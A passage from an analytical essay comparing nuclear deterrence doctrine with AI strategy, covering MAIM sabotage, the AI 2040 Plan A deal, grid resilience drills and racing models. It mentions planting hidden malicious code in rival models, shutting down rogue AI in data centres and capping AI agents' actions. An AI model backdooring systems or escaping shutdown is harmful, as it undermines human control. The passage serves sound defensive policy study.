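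Delaney distinguishes the prediction that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. For the prediction to hold, China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70 percent likely. China must then sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by at least six months (60 percent), and the United States must back down instead of risking a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. These are one researcher's judgments, but even someone who considers each step more likely than not can think the whole sequence unlikely.

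### See it, recognise it, stop it

A second strike can follow an attack that nobody foresaw, but sabotage must come before a rival's breakthrough because its purpose is to prevent it. The saboteur must detect the project in time, recognise that it has become dangerous enough to attack, and be able to halt it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could realistically detect a rival's AI breakthrough, because intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI programmes and security at most AI companies is lax. They particularly want states to watch for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. David Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, has argued that this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say it would take months to years.

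The length of a takeoff matters because espionage and decisions both take time. Suppose a spy service needs two months to notice that a rival has automated its research and one more to confirm it, and that leaders need another month to decide and act. They would have eight months to spare in a year-long takeoff, but a six-week takeoff would end before the spies noticed it. According to Mazarr, a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could then block the attack.

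Delaney also expects a takeoff to be slow enough for China to notice, unless a large algorithmic breakthrough causes a sudden jump in capabilities. Delaney thinks such a jump would be surprising because progress has been fairly steady. But steady progress is weak evidence about a method that nobody has found yet, and spies are most likely to miss this kind of advance. Ride-out planners worry most about this kind of surprise, so MAIM is least useful where they most need protection.

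A government can also detect a rival's AI project but misjudge its danger. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese intelligence could learn every technical detail of an American project and still report that it posed no special danger.

Recognising the threshold may be even harder. A company might begin by letting AI write code, then let it design experiments, then stop checking most of the results. At some point the research becomes fully autonomous, but outsiders may be unable to tell when. A state that feared sabotage could also expand its computing power in steps that each seemed too small to risk a crisis over.

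Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney's example is Russian aircraft near NATO territory. The risk of being shot down restrains Russia even though no rule states exactly what a pilot would have to do to trigger it.

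These examples involve uncertainty about the response, but the victim of a power grid failure or a border incursion by an aircraft at least knows that something has happened. Under MAIM, the state threatening sabotage may not know whether its rival has done what was forbidden. In an earlier essay, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, and that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Like launch on warning, MAIM can fail if a state misses a real signal or acts on a false one.

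Finally, the saboteur has to be able to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to hide underground. Its supply chains are fragile, and protecting everything would take years. A saboteur might not have to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American models, or just claim to have done so, which might stop the US military from trusting them.

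Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If a project could continue on a quarter of 300 similar data centres, an attacker would have to disable more than 225 of them to stop it. Cutting their electricity may not work either. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A foreign saboteur wouldn't need the court order that American officials probably would, but it would still have to deal with backup generators. Even if the data centres were destroyed, researchers would still know how any new algorithm worked.

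If the saboteur had an independent 80 percent chance of getting each of the three steps right, sabotage would succeed about half the time. Whether that deters depends on what else the target would lose. Let *B* be the value of winning the race, *C* the extra loss from an attack beyond the loss of the project, and *s* the chance that sabotage succeeds. If stopping voluntarily is worth zero, racing is worth:

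(1 − *s*)*B* − *sC*

If *C* is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised essentially this objection when they argued that a state that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. When *s* is one-half, the threat of sabotage deters racing only if the extra loss is greater than the prize. The higher steps on the ladder could cause losses that large, but they are the hardest to threaten believably.

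Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that feared sabotage would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it pressed on anyway, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they only slow and shape a rival's project, which is less than "deterrence" usually means.

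### Does MAIM turn secure retaliation upside down?

Mazarr writes that "MAIM inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence. Under mutual assured destruction, each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked, so a first strike was pointless and states did better to be patient. MAIM makes a first strike the main instrument of policy, and a state that waits too long loses its chance to act.

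Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of this description. They say MAIM is about preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That example is closer to prevention than preemption, since it responds to a growing capability. They offered mutual assured destruction as a teaching aid and think critics are wrong to judge MAIM by its standards.

It is fair to defend MAIM by saying that it works differently from nuclear retaliation. But if it does, its supporters can't count the long peace between nuclear powers as evidence that it would be stable. Their evidence would have to come from past cases of preventive sabotage, which are much less reassuring.

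Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage, because a state may hesitate to start a project that is likely to fail, whoever might cause the failure. But they also want states to use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An unexplained fire at a data centre would not give that warning. The engineers might blame faulty wiring, or the government might blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

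Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest argument is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They argue that states will spy on each other and be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a published doctrine, so it would be better to agree on some rules. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives this some theoretical support. In a simple model where the two sides play only once, mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. When Root adds shared risks, such as misuse or a loss of control, cooperation becomes possible. The model supports Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction more than their recommendation, because rational players can choose an outcome that is bad for both.

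Riding out a breakthrough also offers no good protection if the rival loses control of a superintelligence. If the damage were permanent and worldwide, the state couldn't recover. Delaney observes that people who think AI is almost impossible to make safe without a long pause may prefer sabotage, even with some risk of war. People who put more weight on the horrors of nuclear war, or who expect AI to be easier to control, will prefer riding it out. Better intelligence about Chinese data centres wouldn't settle this disagreement.

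### A data centre can't be both well protected and easy to sabotage

The two approaches give opposite advice about the same buildings. Delaney gives one list for people who prefer MAIM and another for those who would rather the United States race ahead. Much of the second list would also suit a government that wanted to ride out an attack. The table combines both lists with Hendrycks and Khoja's recommendations.

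| Decision | To keep sabotage possible and limited | To survive sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Where to build data centres | In remote places, away from military and civilian infrastructure | In hardened sites, possibly underground |
| Computer security | Below the highest level, so that rivals can see in and cyberattacks work | As strong as possible |
| Where to train models | In large, visible centres | Across many linked sites |
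| What to tell rivals | Which activities would provoke sabotage, and how inspectors could check | That sabotage would bring severe retaliation, and that the country isn't seeking to crush them |

In a sabotage regime, remote sites and weak computer security are meant to limit deaths. If a rival can stop a project with a computer virus, it has less reason to use a missile, and a missile that hits a data centre in a desert kills fewer people. But security weak enough for Chinese spies may also be weak enough for a criminal group to steal the model. *Superintelligence Strategy* also aims to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, and such a theft would undermine that aim.

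A government that protects its data centres may see this as purely defensive, but the anonymous reviewer of Rideout warns that Chinese leaders could see it as preparation for a bid to dominate AI. Hendrycks and Khoja would encourage that interpretation, since they treat heavy hardening combined with a refusal to negotiate as confirmation of a rival's hostile intentions. If one country adopted Rideout while its rival believed in MAIM, the most dangerous time would probably be while the protection was being built. The rival would know that sabotage was about to become much harder and might act first.

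The conflict is limited, however, because much of what a country needs to survive isn't used to train frontier models. Better security for ports, hospitals, power stations and military command doesn't stop anyone from sabotaging a superintelligence project, and neither do most defences against enemy drones. A government could strengthen all of these first and postpone the argument over protecting its largest data centres. It couldn't avoid that argument entirely, because those centres might also run the AI it needed for cyber defence.

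### Data centres kept vulnerable on purpose

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, makes deliberate vulnerability part of an international agreement. Its scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040. They publish all AI research, let companies in many countries catch up, and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

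Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then use customer records and the visible size of data centres to find existing chips, and expect to locate about 98.5 percent. All of these would go to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. The monitoring equipment might take one or two years to develop. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) likewise considers rules for data centres verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

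The threat of destruction is meant to stop either side from leaving the deal and using its licensed data centres to race. The critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says each side could destroy the other's computing power if it was willing to lose its own. Some of each side's data centres would be located near the other, with Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia.

Plan A is closer to Cold War deterrence than MAIM is. The superpowers left their cities exposed and protected the weapons that could retaliate. Plan A would instead leave data centres exposed, and would work only if each side's means of destroying the other's could survive a first strike. An attacker would then gain nothing by going first, because it would lose its own data centres in return. Plan A would also rely on inspectors already on site, rather than spies, to detect dangerous projects.

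The arrangement also has weaknesses. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability, and that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests. The threat would also be unequal if one country relied on AI much more than the other. In the scenario, AI can do most office jobs by the mid-2030s, so losing the data centres would be an economic disaster for a country that had adopted AI everywhere and a smaller loss for one that had not. The critical review finds almost no detail on how the partners would make decisions, so it is unclear what they would do if they disagreed about how fast to proceed.

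A secret algorithmic breakthrough is a problem for Plan A too. The scenario's forecasters calculate that a country would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the 1.5 percent of chips it might have hidden. But if its scientists secretly found a method 66 times as efficient as the public ones, the hidden chips could match all its inspected chips. The plan's main protection is its rule that all research becomes public. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* calls this rule the strangest and most important part of the plan, because countries have less reason to race for secrets they can't keep.

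A participant in the forum discussion *AI 2040 Plan A* noted that the plan largely discounts the possibility of a new kind of AI that needs little computing power. The participant mostly agreed, estimating that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing, but considered this an important point of dispute. A hidden team with few chips would struggle to make such a discovery, but it would need to succeed only once, and inspectors would have nothing to inspect.

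The deal might also collapse. *Astral Codex Ten* points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the main American-Russian arms treaties lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. If Plan A ended early, both countries would be racing again, with data centres they had deliberately left open to attack.

### Does riding out depend on intelligence as well?

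The anonymous reviewer sees a contradiction in Rideout. Frelinger and Mueller criticise MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but they then ask a National Intelligence Center for AI to spot dangerous military uses of AI early enough for the United States to develop countermeasures.

A new drone force needs factories, test flights and trained units, so it gives a foreign intelligence service much more to observe than a better method of training AI does. The difference is smaller for software, because a tool that finds flaws in computer networks could go from a laboratory into use without any visible preparation.

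Other proposals for resilience also include intelligence gathering. Mazarr expects reports on AI progress to become more important than reports on foreign armed forces. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI computing, alongside investment in resilience. "Freedom of Action", a later RAND strategy, aims to keep American options open whatever course AI takes, and calls for the ability to understand the most advanced AI systems at home and abroad (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 473*).

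Riding out and sabotage both benefit from good intelligence, but bad intelligence has very different consequences for them.

| Approach | Intelligence misses a real breakthrough | Intelligence reports a breakthrough that isn't real |
|---|---|---|
| Ride-out | General protection still works, but specific countermeasures arrive late | The country wastes money and may alarm its rival |
| Sabotage | The chance to stop the project has gone | The country attacks for no reason and may start a war |

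A state that plans to ride out a rival's AI breakthrough needs warning for only some of its defences. Backup data centres, manual controls and spare communications would help against many kinds of attack, including some that nobody predicted. Without warning, however, the state could begin developing countermeasures to a specific capability only after the rival had used it. Engineers might repair a software flaw within days, but a new sensor or interceptor could take years. The general protections would have to keep the country running in the meantime.

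In the 1950s, RAND advised seeking warning but not depending on it. A National Intelligence Center for AI would fit that advice if its reports helped the government decide what to build next. But if the country's basic defences worked only after the center had raised an alarm, Rideout would have the same weakness as the bomber bases of 1956, which depended on warning.

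## Which design rules carry over to AI systems and the infrastructure they threaten?

An imaginary company runs the high-voltage electricity network for three million people. It has 60 substations, the sites where power lines meet, and a control room that can operate all of them remotely. A commercial AI service sorts the company's security alerts, forecasts demand and checks the company's software for flaws. At one o'clock on a Tuesday morning, the AI service stops responding. An hour later, switches at several substations open, although nobody in the control room has touched them. Intruders are using two flaws that the software's makers don't know about, so no repair exists.

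The company has had no more warning than a bomber base hit by a missile from a nearby submarine. How well it copes depends on what it built, bought and practised beforehand. Six rules from nuclear doctrine suggest what to prepare.

| Rule | Nuclear example | Measure for the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a system by what works after the attack | Counting the missiles that would survive | A minimum supply that staff can deliver by hand |
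| Put protection in place before any alarm | Silos, submarines at sea | Separated networks, offline backups, early repairs |
| Remove single points of failure | Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | Security tools that use different AI models |
| Keep decisions and communications working | A command aircraft always in the air | Authority for the night shift, radios, paper contact lists |
| Make early responses reversible | Bombers that turn back unless ordered on | Disconnecting in steps |
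| Test recovery under realistic conditions | Imaginary raids that avoided American radar | Unannounced drills without the AI service |

An attacker could deliberately target the AI provider on the same night, and a service can also disappear for other reasons. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two powerful new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that public access to Fable 5 returned 18 days later. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions, according to the German broadcaster DW.

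### How much electricity can people deliver by hand?

The Office of Technology Assessment sized the MX system by working out how many shelters it would take for 100 missiles to survive. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, similarly recommends that infrastructure operators start by listing their most important customers, such as military sites and emergency services, and deciding how much each must still receive, in megawatts for electricity or gallons a day for water. It then advises them to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver that amount. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released this guidance jointly with the Australian agency in July, according to WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026).

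Suppose the imaginary company decides that 20 of its 60 substations must keep working. Staff can operate the switches on site, but two people must be there day and night. On 42-hour weeks, that takes eight people per substation, or 160 for all 20. If the company has trained only 60 people, it can keep seven substations running. Doubling everyone's hours would raise this to 15, but exhausted crews make mistakes around high-voltage equipment, and CISA wants operators to be able to run in isolation for weeks to months.

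Manual operation protects the essential supply even if every computer in the control room is useless. It is expensive, because the company has to train about a hundred more people for work that software normally does. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), a RAND researcher, accepts that such fallbacks are less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside automation, but he is more worried about systems redesigned so thoroughly around AI that they can't function without it.

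The fallback could still fail if the intruders have also tampered with equipment inside the substations. The company may also have chosen the wrong 20, since a pumping station that looked unimportant on the list might supply cooling water to a power plant.

### Protection that doesn't wait for an alarm

In May 2026, CISA told operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and supplier connections would be unreliable and intruders would already have some access to their control networks. American officials fear China has prepared such access in case of a war over Taiwan, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the advice. CISA's advice is similar to RAND's advice to the Air Force because it asks operators to plan for an attack that has already got through.

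The main protection is a control network that can work alone. The Australian guidance divides this into separation and isolation. Separation means that the control network shares no working equipment, including switches, routers and computers, with the office network. Isolation is the ability to cut the remaining links and keep operating. The company has to finish the separation beforehand, because nobody can rewire 60 substations during an attack.

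Control-room computers may rely on an office server for the correct time, password checks or backups, and operators may overlook this until somebody disconnects the server. Replacing these shared services means buying and maintaining a second set. A company with sites spread over hundreds of kilometres may also need dedicated optical fibres, or strong encryption where it has to use a telephone company's lines.

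Offline backups protect against an intruder who erases or alters the control software. They need little more than storage and staff time, but they are useless if the company made them after the intruder arrived. Engineers therefore need some older copies and a way to check which are clean.

Taking equipment off the public internet is cheaper still. Kovacs (2026) reported for SecurityWeek that in July 2026 hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems that were exposed to the internet. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells security services, argues in *AI Attacks on OT* that control systems often can't install a fix within three days, so the only deadline their owners control is the one for reducing exposure. The drawback is that engineers may have to drive to a site they used to access from home. A single forgotten modem that a supplier installed for maintenance can also leave the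 equipment still exposed.

### What Project Glasswing gave defenders

Repairing flaws before an attacker finds them is another form of early protection. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

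By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic reported that people could not check, report and repair flaws as fast as the partners found them, and that some volunteers who maintain free software had asked it to slow down.

The backlog is large in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and many commercial products contain. According to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed about one in six and confirmed 94 percent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 629, or about one in eight. Companies that own their code can move faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser.

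Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding the details. It also said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic now publishes details of each open-source flaw after a waiting period, which answers part of the complaint. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, but this is evidence more about carrying out attacks than about finding flaws. If the blog is right about finding flaws, defenders' head start was smaller than it looked, because attackers could already have used other models.

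The imaginary company might have joined Project Glasswing in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power and water (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The company would have had roughly that long to find flaws, get its suppliers to repair them and install the repairs.

It had this chance only because the first developer to build the model chose to share it. A rival state that made the same advance in secret would probably keep the flaws for its own use. Under an American executive order of June 2026, developers can offer new models to the government up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, but they don't have to, and no foreign military laboratory would.

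Repairs prompted by an American model help against a secret foreign one if both models would find the same flaws. Suppose a foreign model can find 1,000 flaws in the software a country depends on, and an American model has already found 700 of them. If maintainers repair one in eight of those 700, the attacker still has more than 900 flaws to use. If they repair nine in ten, 370 remain. That may still be enough for an attacker who needs only two, as in the imaginary Tuesday scenario, so the company still needs a separated network.

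### Backups that fail together

When the AI service stops, the company could switch to another one. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models. A company that had already tested its security tools with one of those models could have switched to it the same evening. A second developer's service would also help if all of Anthropic's models became unavailable, and a smaller model running on the company's own computers would work without an internet connection.

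Two products with different names may use the same model, and two models may run in the same data centre. If a company relies on two services that are each unavailable one day in 100, and their failures are unrelated, it loses both about one day in 10,000. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, it loses both about one day in 900. Buyers therefore have to ask their suppliers which models and data centres they use. Similar control equipment can also share software flaws.

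A second service requires engineering work as well as a subscription. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so engineers have to test every tool with each model and repeat the tests when the tool or the model changes. The model on the company's own computers would probably be weaker and miss some attacks. Staff who can read a security log themselves are the last fallback, and they lose the skill if the AI does all the reading.

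An electricity company can't keep a copy of a commercial model whose weights are secret, so the developer or the government would have to. Each extra copy would give thieves another target. Suppose every site has an independent 10 percent chance of destruction in an attack and a 1 percent chance of theft in a year. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the chance of losing every copy in an attack from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but raises the annual chance of theft from 1 percent to about 3 percent. Encrypting the copies reduces the danger from theft, but then the decryption keys, and someone authorised to use them, also have to survive.

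A government could also pay for idle machines to run the copies, but chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. It would be cheaper to sign contracts that let hospitals, electricity companies and the armed forces take over capacity that other customers normally use. Such contracts would fail if the attack destroyed the data centres they covered, or if officials had promised the same chips to several users.

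### Who can give the order at night?

Ten minutes after the first switch opens, the shift supervisor wants to disconnect the control network, which will interrupt the data that neighbouring grids rely on. If only the chief executive can approve the disconnection, and the company's phones run over the network the intruders have entered, the decision could take hours.

The Australian guidance recommends defining in advance what will trigger each stage of disconnection. It also advises operators to keep a printed copy of the plan, record emergency contacts at other companies and arrange another way to reach their own staff. These measures are cheap and fail mainly through neglect, such as outdated phone numbers or uncharged radios.

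An electricity company that lets its night shift decide whether to disconnect makes a mistaken disconnection more likely, much as Eisenhower made a mistaken launch more likely by authorizing commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. But a mistaken disconnection wastes a night's work and some money, so the company can safely give this authority to far more people than a nuclear state could.

Operators will also compete for outside help. If the same flaw affects fifty companies, they will all call the same equipment makers and emergency repair teams, and they may all need generator fuel. A contract that guarantees priority protects one company at the expense of another. A public authority may have to decide who gets help first.

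Public officials also need to settle what powers they have. Jackson points out that firefighters may have clear authority to cut the power to a burning building, but cutting off a data centre because it might be the source of a harmful AI agent is legally and technically harder. Many customers share a data centre, and its operator may be unable to tell whose software is responsible. Jackson wants data centres to develop ways to shut down one customer's system without disconnecting the rest.

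*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, makes similar proposals for the US government. It recommends contingency plans for AI emergencies, a working group to coordinate the agencies, and help from AI companies in updating CISA's instructions for responding to cyberattacks. It also recommends that the government get better at noticing new AI risks and adapting its policies to them. Both improvements would help prevent an attack or shorten the response, but if an attack came without warning, only the plans and contacts that already existed would be useful.

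### Disconnecting in steps

Bombers could take off on a doubtful alarm because they could turn back. Similarly, an electricity company can respond to one by disconnecting its control network in stages. The Australian guidance gives a five-step example for a fictional transmission company. The costs in the second column are likely examples.

| Step | What the company gives up |
|---|---|
| 1. Block staff working from home | Quick repairs by engineers who are off site |
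| 2. Block remote access from the company's own offices | Convenience, and some monitoring |
| 3. Cut all links between office and control networks | Automatic reports, billing data, software updates |
| 4. Cut less important links to other control networks | Some coordination with neighbouring companies |
| 5. Isolate the control network completely | All outside data and help |

The cheap steps make sense even on very weak evidence. Suppose a successful attack would cost the company $100 million. Blocking remote access costs $50,000 and halves the chance that an attack succeeds, while full isolation costs $5 million and prevents nine attacks in ten. Blocking remote access is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.1 percent. Full isolation is worth the extra money only if that chance is above about 12 percent.

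A gradual plan can be too slow, because an attack run by AI might move through the network faster than managers move through the steps. Cutting outside links also does little against malicious software that is already inside and has its instructions. On the imaginary Tuesday, the switches are already opening, so the supervisor should go straight to the last step and send crews to the substations. Under the Australian guidance, every operator must build the ability to isolate its most vital systems completely.

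Reconnecting is also risky. After several weeks disconnected, the control systems will have missed software updates, and staff will have carried files in on memory sticks that might be infected. The company should check for missing updates and infections before it restores the links.

Before anyone knows whether something is wrong, companies can also limit what their own AI agents do. Jackson suggests capping how fast an agent can act, narrowing its permissions and including a way to stop it. If an agent could open only one substation switch every ten minutes, a person would have time to notice a mistake. But the cap would also slow the agent in an emergency, when the operator might want it to act quickly.

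### Practising the recovery

A plan may allow two days for engineers to rebuild the company's computers from backups. If there are 400 computers, each takes three hours, and six teams work around the clock, the job will take more than eight days. Rebuilding only the 40 computers that the essential supply needs would take 20 hours. The company is more likely to discover these times in a drill than by rereading the plan.

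The Australian guidance advises operators to test isolating all their vital systems at once, because disconnecting them one at a time may not reveal what they depend on. CISA also wants operators to practise replacing equipment and switching to manual operation. CNAS recommends that officials and companies hold regular tabletop exercises, which are discussions like RAND's AI games. These exercises are cheap, but they can't reveal an unreadable backup or a rusted switch.

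In the 1950s RAND complained about war games that fixed the amount of warning in advance. A power company can make the same mistake by announcing its drill for a weekday morning, when the best engineers are at work and the AI service is running. A better test would start at night, remove the AI service and use only the people on shift. It would cost more in overtime and carry some risk of a real power cut, so the company might begin with a few substations when demand is low. Even a hard test can miss a dependency, because its designers can only remove the services they know they rely on.

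### When early warning is worth more

Biology is a useful check on the rule about not waiting for an alarm. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten RAND exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that AI helped create, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning.

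Disease surveillance is compatible with the advice to prepare for no warning at all, because a country must build it before an outbreak, without waiting for an alarm. Surveillance would provide a form of tactical warning, since it would detect the outbreak after it had begun, and a pandemic leaves time to use that warning. If cases double every five days, noticing the outbreak 20 days earlier means facing one-sixteenth as many cases. An intruder's command to open a switch leaves no such time because it takes effect at once.

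Jackson uses the experience of COVID-19 to argue for resilience against biological threats. Prevention has limits, and a country has to get through the first months of a pandemic before other responses, such as a new vaccine, are ready. Jackson concedes that the pandemic also showed how hard resilience is to organise. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, about AI agents attacking infrastructure, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted more resilience before the crisis, a detailed response plan, and faster analysis of cyber incidents. Players in the two exercises faced different threats, and their preferences are opinions rather than tests of what works.

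### Who pays?

Official US advice now covers most of the six rules. CISA has begun trial assessments of whether particular operators can work in isolation. Its regional offices, which do much of this work, have lost many staff to layoffs, retirements and forced moves, although the government has approved 329 new hires across the agency. CISA describes isolation and recovery as ways to reduce the threat within the next few years. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos within a year.

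Small utilities have the least money to prepare. In October 2026 three private organisations, including the consulting company Accenture, announced a $10 million programme of free security tools and training for up to 500 of them, or about $20,000 each. Utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue qualify, and *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026) reports that they make up 97 percent of the total. The money might help a small water company find the equipment it has exposed to the internet, but it would not pay for a separate network.

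Jackson hopes that self-interest will fill part of the gap. He compares a country that wins the race to advanced AI with one that comes second but loses 5 percent less to accidents and misuse. If AI brings the winner benefits of 100 and losses of 95 a year, a runner-up that starts three years later with losses of 90.25 overtakes the winner's total net gain about six years after the winner started. If the winner's losses were only 20, catching up would take more than 200 years. The argument is strong only if AI does almost as much harm as good, and a company that doubts this will see little to gain from resilience.

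A company may also put off protecting itself because its neighbours do. If it isolates its network but the telephone company, the gas supplier and the next grid do not, it may still lose its supply. Jackson notes that security planners faced this problem after the attacks of September 2001, when they proposed that businesses cooperate on protection. Regulators could instead require a minimum standard and let utilities recover the cost through their prices. Even without such a rule, small utilities can take measures that need mostly staff time, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet, printing contact lists and practising manual operation.

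## Where does the comparison with nuclear forces fail?

Second-strike doctrine relies on facts about nuclear weapons, many of which aren't true of AI. For example, a nuclear missile that survives an attack is as dangerous as it was before, a spy cannot acquire it by copying a file, and the government that wants to fire it owns it. The table lists seven differences in order of importance. Some mean that an idea from nuclear strategy doesn't work for AI at all, while others only change what a country has to do to apply it.

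| Nuclear forces | AI and the systems it threatens | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A surviving weapon keeps its deterrent value | A surviving AI industry may keep falling behind | Defeats it if one country's lead grows quickly in every field; otherwise changes the remedy |
| Different weapons mostly fail separately | One software flaw can disable every site | Changes the remedy |
| A stolen design is not yet a weapon | A thief who copies the weights has the model | Changes the remedy |
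| A large attack is obvious and usually traceable | There may be no clear attack, attacker or fitting reply | Weakens threats of retaliation, but not protection |
| The government owns the weapons | Companies own most of the assets | Changes the remedy |
| The opponent has a country to lose | An AI system outside human control may have nothing to lose | Defeats deterrence, but only limits protection |
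| Rivals can see that a force would survive | Secret defences may neither reassure nor deter | Changes the remedy |

### Surviving but falling behind

A missile submarine that escapes an attack can still destroy the same cities a year later, however many new missiles the attacker has built. A surviving AI industry may lose its value much faster, because the victim could keep falling behind even as it recovers. Suppose two countries have equally capable AI until one attacks the other's data centres. The attacker's AI then doubles in capability every 3 months, while the victim's doubles every 12. After a year the attacker's has grown sixteenfold and the victim's twofold, so the attacker is eight times ahead. After two years it is 64 times ahead.

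The example assumes that the victim can't copy the attacker's advances. If it could reproduce each one six months later, it would stay two doublings behind, or a factor of four. A country could live with a constant gap for a long time, but probably not with one that kept widening.

### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most pessimistic case. Tan, a finance researcher, models two countries racing to deploy AGI. The prize is worth *V*, and deploying costs *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each country loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The country that comes second gets a share *S* of the prize. The first to deploy can expect:

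(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

The other can expect:

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*). But deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*), which is higher than the first threshold when the disaster is large. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, because countries in it rush to deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

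Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 100, the AGI has an even chance of being safe and the winner takes everything. The thresholds are then 20 and 120. If the prize is worth 60, the first country to deploy expects to lose 30 and the other expects to lose 50, so both would rather go first. If the disaster is ten times worse, the expected losses are 480 and 500. The advantage of going first is still 20, so in this model a worse disaster doesn't deter either country. It also widens the suicide region, which ran from 20 to 120 and now runs from 20 to 1,020.

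Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back keeps the status quo and a failed first strike is disastrous for the attacker. In that standoff, a larger *D* makes attacking less attractive. Tan argues that the loser of an AGI race has no second strike to threaten. If the winner's AGI works, the winner dominates the loser in every field, and if it fails, both are ruined.

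Three assumptions produce this result. One is that the winner takes almost everything. Tan assumes this rather than deriving it, and Fearon gives a reason to doubt it, arguing that nuclear weapons would still protect a country that fell behind in AI. But letting the loser keep a modest share changes little. If the loser kept a fifth of the prize, the lower threshold in the example would rise only from 20 to about 33, and the suicide region would disappear only if the loser kept about 45 percent. Tan suggests a treaty to share the prize, though a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival might not honour one.

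Another assumption is that the two countries have the same chance of building safe AGI and the same loss if it goes wrong. Dropping this assumption can make matters worse. If a country in the example thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.6 and its rival's with probability 0.5, it would rather go first, however small the prize, because going first also keeps the rival from deploying a more dangerous system.

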